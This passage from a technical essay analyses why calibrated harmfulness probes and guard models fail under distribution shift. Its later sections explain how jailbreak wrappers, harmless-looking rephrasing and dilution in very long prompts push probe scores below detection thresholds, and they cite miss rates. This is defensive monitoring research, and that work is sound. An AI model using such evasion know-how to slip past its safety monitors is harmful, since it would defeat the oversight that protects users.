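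Platt scaling with a positive slope and isotonic regression can only produce non-decreasing maps. Even if the developer refitted them on labelled target prompts, the best resulting map here would give a nearly constant probability of 0.5, which would be calibrated but useless for filtering.

Partial reversals are harder to recognise. Suppose half of the harmful prompts are plain requests with scores distributed as N(2, 1), and the other half come from an attack family with scores distributed as N(−5, 1). The correct probability of harm is about 0.98 at a score of −5, below 0.01 at −2 and above 0.99 at 2. A rule with two thresholds would separate the classes almost perfectly, but AUROC is 0.51. Isotonic regression refitted on this target distribution would pool nearly all the low-scoring prompts, both attacks and benign, at a probability of about one third.

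*Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (2016) shows a milder case in a simulation that fits bell curves with different variances to comparison scores for same-origin and different-origin samples. The fitted log-likelihood ratio rises with the score until just past the mean of the same-origin scores, then falls, because the same-origin curve drops off faster. No increasing map can follow that rise and fall. The fall comes more from the fitted bell curves than from the underlying scores, but it shows that an increasing relation between score and likelihood ratio is an assumption.

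Tasche calls it a strong assumption that "might be less often true than one would hope for". His argument is about the true source probability given all the features, which is a better score than a probe's.

A reversal can also be undetectable from unlabelled traffic. Afrin and Shihab construct a case in which scores of 1/4 and 3/4 are equally common. On the source, the score equals the chance of a positive label. On the target, that chance is 3/4 for a score of 1/4 and 1/4 for a score of 3/4. The distribution of scores and the overall share of positives are the same on both, but the average calibration error rises from 0 to 1/2.

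### Why covariate shift alone is enough

The failures above came from changes in the scores within a class or in the class proportions. Covariate shift can also break a map that uses only the score, even though each prompt is as harmful as before.

In the example, the map gives 0.9 for a score of 0.55. Suppose the source prompts with this score are either requests to break into a particular company's network, which are always harmful, or exercises from a computer-security course, which never are. If 90% of them are break-in requests, 0.9 is correct. The operator then installs the same filter on a teaching platform, where only 10% of the prompts with this score are break-in requests. The correct probability is now 0.1, so the map is off by 0.8, even though no prompt's score or label has changed.

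In general, the correct probability at a score is a weighted average:

P(harm given s) = sum over kinds k of (share of kind k among prompts scoring s) × P(harm given k)

Under covariate shift, the mix of prompts changes but each prompt's probability of harm stays the same. The average probability of harm at each score stays the same for every possible mix only if all prompts with the same score have the same probability of harm. Statisticians call such a score sufficient. A linear probe's score is unlikely to be sufficient because it depends on only one direction in the activations. A calibration map that takes only this score as input cannot distinguish a familiar prompt from a new one with the same score.

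Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, measure the hidden variation. Their illustration is a calibrated cancer-risk classifier that assigns 0.6 to a group of people. Half of the group might all have cancer, while only 20% of the other half do. (If the second half became three times as numerous as the first, the right answer for the group would be 0.4.) They call the cost of this variation the grouping loss. For a prediction p, let c be the share of positives among inputs that get p, and q the true probability given the full input. The expected Brier score then splits into three parts:

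Brier = average of (p − c)² + average of (c − q)² + average of q(1 − q)

These are the calibration loss, the grouping loss and the irreducible loss. For the prompts that score 0.55 on the source, p and c are both 0.9 and q is either 0 or 1, so the calibration loss is 0, the grouping loss is 0.09 and the irreducible loss is 0. On the teaching platform the grouping loss is still 0.09, but c drops to 0.1, so the calibration loss is 0.64 and the Brier score rises from 0.09 to 0.73. The operator could not have detected this risk with any calibration metric on the source, because all of the loss there was grouping loss, which a calibration plot does not show.

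Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested real networks for grouping loss by splitting inputs with similar scores into regions and comparing the regions' accuracy. On ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys and other renditions of familiar objects, one image classifier was calibrated on average after isotonic regression, but it was strongly overconfident on one part of the inputs and underconfident on another. A text classifier trained on five topics had grouping loss on five unseen topics, but the team found no evidence of it on the familiar ones. Their method gives a lower bound on grouping loss, so it can miss some variation. Neither network is a probe, but the results suggest that accuracy among inputs with similar scores tends to vary more when the inputs are unfamiliar.

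Pampari and Ermon showed this miscalibration on synthetic data. They drew source and target points from two Gaussian distributions of different shapes and labeled both with the same rule. They then fitted an imperfect classifier and an isotonic map on the source points. Where predictions fell between 0.7 and 0.8, between 70% and 80% of source points were positive, as calibration requires, but nearly 100% of target points were. On the target, the isotonic map made some of the classifier's predictions less calibrated. Pampari and Ermon note that a classifier able to learn the true rule would have been calibrated on both source and target.

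That remark explains an apparent contradiction with van Amsterdam, who proves that a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated under covariate shift. His theorem requires the prediction to equal the true probability at every input, and every target input to be possible under the source distribution. Platt scaling aims for a much weaker calibration, which only has to hold on average among prompts with the same score. The prediction of 0.9 at a score of 0.55 is wrong for every prompt that gets it.

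Van Amsterdam's framework also suggests why jailbreaks are an especially difficult kind of shift. He separates models that predict an effect from its causes, such as a heart attack from cholesterol, from models that predict a cause from its effects, such as a disease from its symptoms. A harmfulness probe resembles the second kind if "harmful" refers to the user's intent, because the intent produces the prompt. A rise in the number of attackers is then a label shift, which preserves how well the probe ranks prompts. A new jailbreak wrapper instead changes how a given intent turns into text. Van Amsterdam writes that when the environment acts directly on the effect in this way, data from the old environment support no conclusion about ranking or calibration in the new one.

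The damage from covariate shift has a limit when source and target overlap. Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, derive a bound on how far the loss can move. Let r(x) be the density ratio, meaning how many times more common the input x is on the target than on the source. With both averages taken over the source,

|target loss − source loss| ≤ √(average of (1 − r)² × average of loss²)

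In the teaching-platform example, r is 1/9 for break-in requests and 9 for exercises. With the Brier score as the loss, the bound is 0.68 and the actual change is 0.64. If a prompt has zero probability under the source distribution, r is infinite and the bound doesn't limit the error. This may well be the case for a jailbreak family invented after calibration, even if its scores fall well inside the fitted range.

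### What each error looks like on a reliability plot

A reliability plot groups prompts by predicted probability and plots each group's observed share of harmful prompts against its average prediction. Calibrated predictions lie on the diagonal. The table shows how the changes discussed so far, and one more, affect the worked example. The intercept and slope come from regressing the target's labels on the frozen map's log-odds.

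| Change on the target | Correct log-odds | Intercept | Slope | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4s | 0 | 1 | 0.998 |
| Harmful share falls to 1% | 4s − 4.6 | −4.6 | 1 | 0.998 |
| All scores rise by 1 | 4s − 4 | −4 | 1 | 0.998 |
| All scores halve | 8s | 0 | 2 | 0.998 |
| All scores double | 2s | 0 | 0.5 | 0.998 |
| Class means move to −1 and 1 | 2s | 0 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| Harmful scores move to N(0, 1) | 2s + 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
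| Harmful scores move to N(−2, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Harmful scores move to N(−4, 1) | −2s − 6 | −6 | −0.5 | 0.08 |

A pure intercept error puts the whole curve on one side of the diagonal. With 1% harmful prompts, the curve stays near the bottom of the plot and rises only at the far right. A positive intercept would bend it above the diagonal. The medical guidance paper *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) calls the intercept the "height" of the miscalibration and the slope its "width".

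A slope below 1 makes the curve flatter than the diagonal. When scores double, prompts with a prediction of 0.02 are harmful 12% of the time, and prompts with a prediction of 0.98 are harmful 88% of the time. The curve crosses the diagonal at 0.5, lying above it on the left and below it on the right. A slope above 1 gives a steeper S-shaped curve that lies below the diagonal on the left and above it on the right.

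The new jailbreak family combines the two errors. The correct probability is 0.50 where the map gives 0.02, and 0.88 where it gives 0.50. The two agree at 0.98, and above that the map is very slightly too high. Almost the entire plot therefore lies above the diagonal, and a reader might mistake the error for a simple underestimate of the harmful share. Adding a constant to the log-odds would not correct it. A constant of 4 would make the average prediction match the harmful share, but the resulting map would be too high for every score above −1 and too low for every score below it.

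The reported intercept depends on the convention. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* fixes the slope at 1 when it estimates the intercept, which gives 4 for the new family. The regression behind the table estimates the slope and intercept together, which gives an intercept of 2. Both values correctly describe the same map, but they can't be compared with each other.

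The average prediction is an even cruder summary. Afrin and Shihab prove that the average calibration error is at least as large as the difference between the mean prediction and the share of positives. For the new family, the mean prediction is 0.27 and the share of positives is 0.50, so the error is at least 0.23. But the error can be large even when the difference is zero. After all scores double, the mean prediction still equals the share of positives, 0.50, and the map is badly overconfident.

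A reliability plot does not always show a loss of ranking. It does show severe losses: the frozen map's plot is a horizontal line at the harmful share if harmful and benign scores have the same distribution, and it slopes downwards if the ranking reverses. Smaller losses don't show in the plot once someone refits the map. Refitting on labelled prompts from the new family would give σ(2s + 2), whose reliability plot is a perfect diagonal, but AUROC would still be 0.92. A histogram of the predictions shows part of the loss, because more of them lie near 0.5.

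Each of these patterns can have more than one cause. Three rows of the table have a slope of 0.5, for three different reasons. An intercept of about −4 can come from a drop in the share of harmful inputs or a general rise in scores. Similarly, according to *How to develop, externally validate, and update multinomial prediction models* (2023), a medical model's lower slope on a new group of patients may reflect a different mix of patients, although a low slope is also a familiar sign of overfitting.

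### When a frozen map is underconfident

A shift can also make a map underconfident. Halving every score does this, and so does moving to a target that is easier to classify than the source. Suppose a developer calibrates on deliberately difficult prompts, with benign scores N(−1, 1) and harmful scores N(1, 1), and fits logit p = 2s. If ordinary traffic has means of −2 and 2, the correct slope is 4, and the frozen map gives half the correct log-odds. Calibration sets full of alarming but harmless questions, like XSTest, could plausibly have this effect, but only if the ordinary harmful prompts are also easier to recognise. Van Amsterdam observes that models can separate cases better in a new setting than in the training data when fewer people in the new setting have a risk near 50%.

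Underconfidence mostly causes extra checks. In the invented cascade, a prompt gets a second check if its probability is between about 0.005 and 0.9. On the source in the worked example, that is about a quarter of benign prompts. If all scores halve and the map stays frozen, about three quarters of benign prompts fall in that range, although the probe separates the classes as well as before.

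## What happened to calibrated classifiers in dataset-shift studies

The previous section's numbers came from an invented example with clean bell curves. Experiments on real classifiers also apply a frozen calibration map to changed inputs and measure the calibration error. Most use image classifiers, while more recent ones use guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to judge whether a text is safe. Neither is a linear probe on a model's activations, but the calibration maps work the same way.

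### Blurred photographs and scrambled ad data

Ovadia and colleagues ran a benchmark whose question later studies took up. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, and fitted a temperature on unaltered validation images. They then tested the networks on 80 distorted versions of each test set, covering 16 kinds of corruption, such as Gaussian blur, at five intensities. These corruptions change the images but not their correct labels, so the shift is close to pure covariate shift.

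They also used Criteo, a set of 37 million online ads, about a quarter of which users clicked. To create a shift, they replaced categorical features with random values at a fixed rate, which roughly imitates categories appearing and disappearing over time.

Their ECE differs slightly from the one defined earlier because it compares the classifier's confidence in its predicted class with the share of correct predictions. The table gives the quartiles of this ECE over the shifted versions of each dataset.

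| Dataset | Calibration | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| CIFAR-10 | Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| ImageNet | None | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| ImageNet | Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Criteo | None | 0.041 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Criteo | Temperature scaling | 0.055 | 0.113 | 0.149 |

On both image datasets, the calibration error with a frozen temperature was low under mild corruption and much higher under severe corruption. On CIFAR-10, it was eight times as high at the 75th percentile as at the 25th. Temperature scaling still beat no calibration at every quartile, but its benefit shrank as the corruption got worse. It cut the CIFAR-10 error by about 61% at the median and 38% at the 75th percentile.

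A plausible reason is that the original networks were overconfident on ordinary images and even more so on corrupted ones. The fitted temperature helps on both, but it corrects only the overconfidence present in the validation images, so the extra overconfidence from the corruption remains.

On the ad data, temperature scaling made results worse at every quartile. The median Brier score also rose, from 0.385 to 0.391. A fitted temperature below 1 could explain this. If the network was slightly underconfident on the validation data, the fit would have sharpened its predictions, and sharper predictions do more damage once random values replace some of the features. Ovadia and colleagues found that the Brier score on this dataset deteriorated mostly because calibration got worse, and less because the network became worse at separating clicks from non-clicks.

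In the text experiment, a small recurrent network was trained on ten of the twenty topics in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts to online discussion groups, and then given posts from the other ten. None of the network's possible answers is right for such a post, so calibration error can't be computed, but the network should become less certain. Temperature scaling did not noticeably increase its uncertainty on the unfamiliar topics. In a similar test with DNA sequences, a classifier trained on ten kinds of bacteria also received sequences from 60 others. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

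Ovadia and colleagues did not test isotonic regression. They used synthetic corruptions, which left open whether their results hold for shifts that occur outside the laboratory.

### Natural shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues addressed both gaps. They trained 420 models on eight image tasks in which the shift comes from differences in data collection. They trained mammography models on images from one scanner and tested them on images from others. For chest X-rays, they trained on one public collection and tested on another with different scanners, patients and disease rates. Other tasks changed the hospital's tissue-staining protocol, the location of wildlife cameras, or the type of picture, from photographs to sketches and clip art.

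The calibrators included temperature scaling, isotonic regression and a hybrid of the two. Each was fitted on data from the original setting and then frozen. The seven tasks whose calibration set sizes the paper lists had at least 6,630 calibration images each, so isotonic regression had far more data than most probe developers could give it.

Roschewitz and colleagues plot the calibration errors but do not tabulate them, so the comparison rests on their statistical tests, which ranked the methods for each combination of network architecture and task. They found no significant difference under shift among calibrators fitted on the same kind of data, including isotonic regression and temperature scaling, though the test pools six architectures over eight tasks and could miss a modest difference. The extra flexibility of isotonic regression showed no robustness benefit, and there is little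 reason to expect one. A more flexible curve fits the source more closely, but the error under shift arises because the source and target have different curves.

Adding a small set of unrelated images to the calibration data did help, but it involved a tradeoff. On five of the eight tasks, methods with lower error under shift tended to have higher error on the original distribution. The worked example from the previous section shows how this happens. If the class means move from −2 and 2 to −1 and 1, the frozen map needs a temperature of 2 to be correct on the target. But at that temperature, a source prompt with a score of 0.5 gets a probability of 0.73 when the correct value is 0.88. The same map is used for both distributions, so correcting it for an expected shift adds some error if the shift doesn't happen.

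After calibration, no training loss consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy. Before calibration, combining label smoothing (which softens the 0/1 training labels, much as Platt's targets do) with a penalty on overconfident outputs gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. Averaging the predictions of several networks improved calibration under shift, as Ovadia and colleagues had also found.

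### Guard models and jailbreaks

Of the classifiers in these studies, guard models are the most similar to harmfulness probes. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine of them on twelve benchmarks in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. A guard model reads a prompt or a response and generates a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". The researchers converted the model's logits for the two words into a probability.

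The six guards that can classify prompts were poorly calibrated. Each averaged an ECE between 0.144 and 0.285 over seven ordinary prompt benchmarks. Several guards put most of their predictions above 90% confidence. In the appendix, Liu and colleagues exempt three of the nine guards from this overconfidence: both versions of Aegis-Guard, and MD-Judge, which classifies only responses.

ECE computed from the predicted class can also hide a one-sided error. Suppose a guard gives half of the prompts a 0.2 probability of harm and the other half 0.8, but the true shares of harmful prompts are 0.3 and 0.9. Every probability is 0.1 too low. The guard's confidence in its predicted class is always 80%, and its accuracy is 70% in the first group and 90% in the second, or 80% overall, so its ECE is 0. The same cancellation could occur on any benchmark that mixes safe and harmful prompts.

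For all six guards, the error was 1.8 to 2.9 times as high on prompts with jailbreaks. The next table shows these results and two attempts at correction. The last column is calculated from the probabilities the paper reports for a blank input, for reasons explained below.

| Guard | ECE, ordinary prompts | ECE, jailbreaks | Jailbreaks, temperature scaling | Jailbreaks, contextual calibration | Change in log-odds of harm from contextual calibration |
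|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 0.285 | 0.693 | 0.656 | 0.587 | +1.1 |
| Llama-Guard2 | 0.229 | 0.596 | 0.576 | 0.350 | +4.5 |
| Llama-Guard3 | 0.161 | 0.462 | 0.445 | 0.363 | +2.3 |
| Aegis-Guard-D | 0.227 | 0.404 | 0.408 | 0.545 | −0.9 |
| Aegis-Guard-P | 0.220 | 0.544 | 0.519 | 0.525 | +0.1 |
| WildGuard | 0.144 | 0.349 | 0.343 | 0.262 | +5.3 |

Liu and colleagues tested temperature scaling as a frozen map, fitting one temperature per guard on the 450 prompts of XSTest and applying it to every other benchmark. On XSTest itself, where the same prompts were used for fitting and testing, the average ECE of the six guards fell from 0.156 to 0.110. On the other six ordinary prompt benchmarks, the average was 0.220 before scaling and 0.221 after. On jailbreaks it fell from 0.508 to 0.491. Temperature scaling did somewhat better on response classification, where the average over the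 nine guards fell from 0.213 to 0.198. The paper calls temperature scaling effective, but on prompts it helped little outside XSTest.

*Safety-Flag*, a July 2026 preprint by Hu, reports a much larger gain. Hu tested six general-purpose language models as moderators on about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks. All six were overconfident, and fitting one temperature per model cut the error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. But Hu pooled the items from all seven benchmarks, fitted the temperature on half and tested it on the other half, so there was no shift between fitting and testing. The two studies also used different models, so the lack of shift may not fully explain the larger gain. Still, the difference fits the image studies, where the same map works well on data like those it was fitted on and poorly elsewhere.

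Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. The researchers give the guard a single space as a blank input and record how likely it is to answer "safe". They then divide each class's probability by its value for the blank input. For two classes, this adds a constant to the log-odds of harm, which changes the intercept but not the slope. WildGuard, for instance, gives a blank input a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the constant is log(0.995/0.005), or +5.3.

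The constants in the last column explain most of the jailbreak results. Contextual calibration raised the log-odds of harm for five guards, and the error fell for all five. It lowered the log-odds for Aegis-Guard-D, and the error rose. The jailbreak prompts are presumably all harmful, since they wrap requests from a benchmark of harmful behaviours, so almost any increase in the log-odds will look like better calibration there. For WildGuard, contextual calibration cut the ECE to 0.002 or less on two benchmarks that contain only harmful prompts. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, where about 70% of the prompts are safe, it made WildGuard label far more prompts unsafe and raised the ECE from 0.338 to 0.587.

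Batch calibration, a third method, estimates the constant from a batch of unlabelled target prompts. It raised the average error on ordinary prompts for all six guards. The researchers suspect this happened because the share of harmful prompts varies across benchmarks. That makes sense, because centring a batch's predictions assumes that the batch is balanced, which is clearly false when every prompt in it is harmful.

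In the jailbreak results, WildGuard has an oddly high ECE of 0.349 for a classifier with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 92.8% on the same set. That F1 means at most 13.4% of its predictions were wrong, so if it were overconfident throughout, its ECE could not exceed 0.134. If both figures are right, WildGuard must have been underconfident on many attacks that it classified correctly, so it is too simple to say that the jailbreak wrappers made it overconfident.

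Liu and colleagues also compared responses to jailbreaks from ten language models and found that each guard's calibration varied widely depending on which model wrote the responses. Llama-Guard's ECE ranged from 0.105 to 0.494. Some of that variation is probably noise, because each group held only 33 to 69 responses, and sorting so few into 15 confidence bins tends to inflate ECE.

### A comparison of temperature scaling and isotonic regression

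Virdee's July 2026 preprint, *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers*, appears to compare the two maps directly. Across its four conditions, C1 to C4, temperature scaling looks far better, with calibration slopes between 0.76 and 0.95, compared with 0.14 to 0.27 for isotonic regression. Isotonic regression worsened the Brier score in three of the four conditions, by up to 0.056.

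Virdee names no dataset, classifier or sample size, and describes the conditions only as controlled perturbations. Virdee applied both maps separately within each condition, and it is unclear whether a map fitted in one condition was ever applied unchanged in another. The paper gives no confidence intervals for the slopes or the Brier scores.

The isotonic slopes also depend on where the analyst clips outputs of 0 and 1. Suppose an isotonic map outputs only 0 and 1, in equal numbers, and is wrong 2% of the time in each group. Its calibration slope is 0.28 if the outputs are clipped at one in a million and 0.56 if they are clipped at one in a thousand. Virdee doesn't report the clipping limit, so a slope of 0.14 could reflect a badly overfitted map or an ordinary one with a few confident mistakes. The preprint gives too little detail to count as evidence for either method.

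### From these classifiers to probes

Calibration maps for image networks, guards and linear probes all assume that a given score will correspond to the same probability on new inputs. Guards are also mechanically similar to probes, because in a standard language model the difference between the logits for "unsafe" and "safe" is a linear function of the final layer's activations. But fine-tuning has shaped the whole network behind a guard's readout, whereas a probe is fitted to existing activations without changing them, so a guard's ECE is not an estimate of a probe's.

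These studies tested temperature scaling, which has no intercept, and not Platt's two-parameter curve. That limits what they show about harmfulness filters. Corrupting an image mostly makes every class harder to recognise, so raising the temperature is a reasonable response. A higher temperature suits a jailbreak less well, because a jailbreak lowers only the harmful prompts' scores. With the new jailbreak family in the worked example, a temperature of 2 raises the frozen map's probability at a score of −1 from 0.02 to only 0.12, and no temperature raises it to the correct 0.50. Platt's intercept could move the curve far enough, but only if someone refitted it with labelled prompts from the new family.

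Image corruptions, unlike attacks, are also not designed to fool the classifier, so even the worst of the 80 that Ovadia and colleagues tested may be too mild a comparison. They applied all 80 to every test set and reported the spread of errors, so the median describes a typical corruption. Attackers can try many wrappers and keep the ones that get through, so the upper end of the spread is a better guide than the median to what a filter would face.

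## Why new jailbreak families move a harmfulness probe's score

An attacker who rewrites a harmful request as a story changes the language model's activations, but the probe's score changes only to the extent that those activations move along the probe's weight vector w. The effect of a new jailbreak family therefore depends on which features of the training prompts were encoded in w during training.

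### What a linear score registers

Let x be the activation of a plain harmful request and x + δ its activation inside a wrapper. The score changes by

w·δ = ‖w‖·‖δ‖·cos θ

where θ is the angle between δ and w. Suppose, with invented values, that w has length 1, δ has length 20 and cos θ is −0.1. The score falls by 2, enough to move the harmful prompts of the worked example from a mean of 2 to a mean of 0. Yet 99% of the squared length of δ is perpendicular to w, and the activation may still contain everything needed to recognise the request as harmful.

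A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with w, so a random shift of the same length would move the score by about 0.3. A large drop means the wrapper's effect lines up with w to some degree. This can happen because logistic regression gives weight to any feature that separated the classes in training, even if it is unrelated to harm.

Take an invented probe whose harmful training prompts differed from the benign ones in content and also in phrasing. Let h be 1 for harmful content and −1 for harmless content, let t be 1 for the phrasing typical of the harmful set and −1 otherwise, and let the score be

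s = 0.5h + 1.5t + noise with variance 1

The class means are 2 and −2, as in the worked example, so the probe looks excellent on its own data. But harmful requests in unfamiliar phrasing score −1 on average, and harmless requests in phrasing typical of harmful ones score +1. Testing on held-out prompts from the same datasets would not reveal this, because content and phrasing always go together in those datasets.

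The resulting calibration error depends on who uses the wrapper. If benign users also write their prompts that way, both classes' scores drop by 2, the ranking stays the same, and the correct map becomes 4s + 8, so only the intercept is wrong. If only attackers use it, the shift is the same as with the worked example's new jailbreak family, so the slope is wrong as well and AUROC falls. At a score of −1, the correct probability is 0.98 if benign users also use the wrapper and 0.50 if only attackers do, although the harmful scores move equally far in both cases.

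### Phrasing and trigger words

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *False Sense of Security*, tested whether real probes depend on such surface features. According to the 2025 preprint, they trained support vector machines on the last-layer activation of each prompt's final token, for seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Each probe was trained on one benign and one harmful dataset, and classified held-out prompts from those datasets with over 98% accuracy.

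They then trained probes on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, plus one of two harmful datasets, and tested them on datasets not used in training. The probes flagged between 0% and 31% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43% of those in AdvBench. Both sets contain plain requests without wrappers, so the drop came from the change of dataset alone. The probes also flagged 5% to 21% of the benign prompts in Dolly, another instruction set.

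In 14 of the 28 comparisons between a harmful test set and Dolly, the probe flagged a smaller share of the harmful prompts than of the benign ones. A probe with a sound ranking can't do that at any cutoff, so part of the ranking must have reversed. The low recall is therefore more than an intercept error that a lower cutoff would correct. One possible reason for the reversal is that one of the harmful training sets, ForbiddenQuestions, consists of questions, while AdvBench and Alpaca mostly contain commands. A probe could score well in training by treating commands as benign.

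Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by having GPT-4o replace the harmful words in harmful prompts but keep the grammar. A question about making a bomb, for example, became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The invented probe above would flag 84% of harmless prompts written in the harmful phrasing, so a heavy weight on phrasing could produce errors of this size. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe but alarming questions, so individual words matter too.

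A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the familiar datasets, mostly above 95%. This shows that vocabulary can separate the classes in these datasets, but the probes may use other features. The word-replacement test is stronger evidence that the probes rely on wording, although the replacements produced odd sentences that resemble harmful prompts more than ordinary benign prompts do. Including such sentences among a probe's benign training examples might make it rely less on phrasing.

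The models labelled 96.5% to 100% of prompts correctly when asked whether each was safe. They can evidently compute whether a request is harmful, but the probes don't recover that information from the activation they read.

Surface features can also inflate results outside chat. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026), a preprint about computer-use agents, a linear probe detected malicious on-screen instructions with an AUROC of 0.998 on 20 test runs. Follow-up controls suggested that the probe could be responding to surface features of the added text, such as how much there was, rather than to its malicious content.

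### When the request stays and the wrapper changes

*Before the Last Token* (Doda, preprint, May 2026) compared the same kind of harmful request with and without a jailbreak wrapper. The probes either came from SafeSwitch, a safety system that uses a probe on the last prompt token to decide whether to intervene, or copied its design. Each probe computes 64 weighted sums of the activation and classifies the prompt from those, so it responds to movement in 64 directions, whereas a plain linear probe responds to movement in one. The probes were trained only on unwrapped prompts. Doda then put held-out harmful requests into jailbreak templates and kept the cutoff at 0.5.

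| Model | Plain requests flagged | Wrapped requests flagged | Wrapped requests flagged with 1,024 sums | Benign XSTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 78.0% | 23.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 87.6% | 32.5% |
| OLMo3-7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 55.7% | 36.0% |

If the scores were normally distributed and wrapping shifted them without changing their spread, these drops in recall would mean that the average harmful score fell by 0.5 to 1.3 standard deviations. In the worked example, a fall of one standard deviation changes the correct map from 4s to 3s + 1.5, so the original slope and intercept would both be wrong. Lowering the cutoff would catch some of the missed attacks but add to the false alarms on XSTest, which are already frequent.

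Making the probe 16 times wider helped modestly on Llama and barely on Mistral, and it hurt on OLMo3. A wider probe can respond to more directions, but its training prompts contained no jailbreak wrappers, so nothing in training led it to weight the directions in which wrappers shift a prompt's activations.

To locate the missed jailbreaks, Doda subtracted the average activation of benign training prompts from that of the missed jailbreaks. Only 2.4% to 3.5% of the squared length of this difference lies within the 64 directions, and the rest has no effect on the probe. This share is less extreme than it sounds, because a random direction would have about 1.6% of its squared length there, and even the difference between plain harmful and benign prompts has only 9% to 13%. A small share was also likely from the start, because the missed jailbreaks are by definition the ones that the probe scored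 low. Still, they differ from benign prompts mostly in ways that don't change the probe's output.

The activation may also represent the request more weakly by the last token. Doda found the original request word for word inside the wrapper in 279 missed jailbreaks. In all of them, the probe's score was above the cutoff at some token in the request and below it at the end of the prompt. But the same probes scored above the cutoff at some token in every benign XSTest prompt, so a high score at a single token is weak evidence of harm.

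Doda got better results by modelling how activations change from token to token. This method flagged 97% to 98% of the wrapped requests and only 6% to 15% of the XSTest prompts. However, the test sets contained no harmless requests in the same templates, so the method may be responding partly to the templates.

### Long prompts

A long prompt can hide a request without any clever disguise. If a probe averages its score over n tokens, of which k belong to a harmful request, the result is

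s = (k/n)·(average score of the request) + (1 − k/n)·(average score of the rest)

Suppose a harmful request's 500 tokens score 4 on average and the surrounding code scores −2. The average is 1 in a 1,000-token prompt and −1.997 in a 900,000-token prompt, which is almost the −2 of the code alone. At that length, harmful and benign prompts have nearly the same score distribution, so the score no longer reliably ranks harmful prompts above benign ones.

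This explains why the averaging linear probe of Kramár and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, missed 99.1% of attacks in very long prompts. They trained it only on short prompts. Their long benign prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and they built the long attacks similarly.

Taking the highest token score avoids the dilution, but the maximum tends to grow with the number of tokens. If token scores were independent draws from N(0, 1), the expected maximum would be about 3.2 for 1,000 tokens and 4.9 for a million. Longer benign prompts would therefore score higher without being more harmful. If attack scores rose by the same amount, only the intercept would be wrong. But an attack's highest score may already come from the request, in which case extra code adds little to it, so the classes move closer together and the correct slope falls too.

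The Gemini results show this tradeoff at fixed thresholds. One probe that adds up 20 maxima missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of long benign prompts. A linear probe that takes the peak of a moving average missed 1.7% and flagged 13.6%. The nonlinear sliding-window probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 3.0% and flagged 1.2%. Another nonlinear probe, trained on long prompts, missed 1.3% and flagged 1.2%, but its training cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts.

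### From one attack family to another

Adding known jailbreaks to the training data helps against a new family only if the families affect activations in similar ways. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) studied a related question in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, using 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests. Their total of 10,800 attempts presumably includes the 300 unmodified requests, since 35 × 300 is 10,500.

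Kirch's probes predict whether a jailbreak succeeds, meaning that the model produces output an automated grader labels harmful. Every request in the collection is harmful, so a harmfulness probe should flag all of them. A jailbreak that the model refuses is therefore a negative for Kirch's probes but a positive for a harmfulness probe.

The probes were more than 80% accurate for three of the five models, and at least 70% accurate for the other two, on attack methods present in training. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing, except for a Mistral model, which they describe as not safety-tuned.

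If a probe ranks a balanced test set well, a misplaced cutoff can lower its accuracy to 50% but no further. So if the held-out sets were balanced, as the study's main sets were, accuracy below 50% means the ranking reversed for some attack methods. This is only indirect evidence about harmfulness probes, because whether a jailbreak succeeds depends on the model's refusal behaviour as well as on the prompt. But it suggests that labelled examples of known wrappers may be little help in predicting which way a new one will move the activations.

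### Features that identify a dataset

In the workshop paper *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) looked for a general reason why probes do worse on unfamiliar data. Fomin trained logistic regression probes on 18 datasets of attacks and benign prompts, 105,000 prompts in all. Many of the datasets contain only attacks or only benign prompts, so any feature that identifies one of these datasets also predicts the label. A separate classifier identified the correct dataset from the raw activations for 89% of prompts.

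The probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when the training and test data both included prompts from every dataset. When Fomin trained it on all datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset, the pooled AUROC was 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

Offsets between probes, which are intercept errors, probably account for part of this gap. The pooled AUROC combines scores from many probes, one for each missing dataset, so it falls if one probe's scores all run higher than another's, even when each probe ranks its own prompts well. Fomin found that the best cutoff varied widely across missing datasets, which suggests that the probes' scores are offset from one another.

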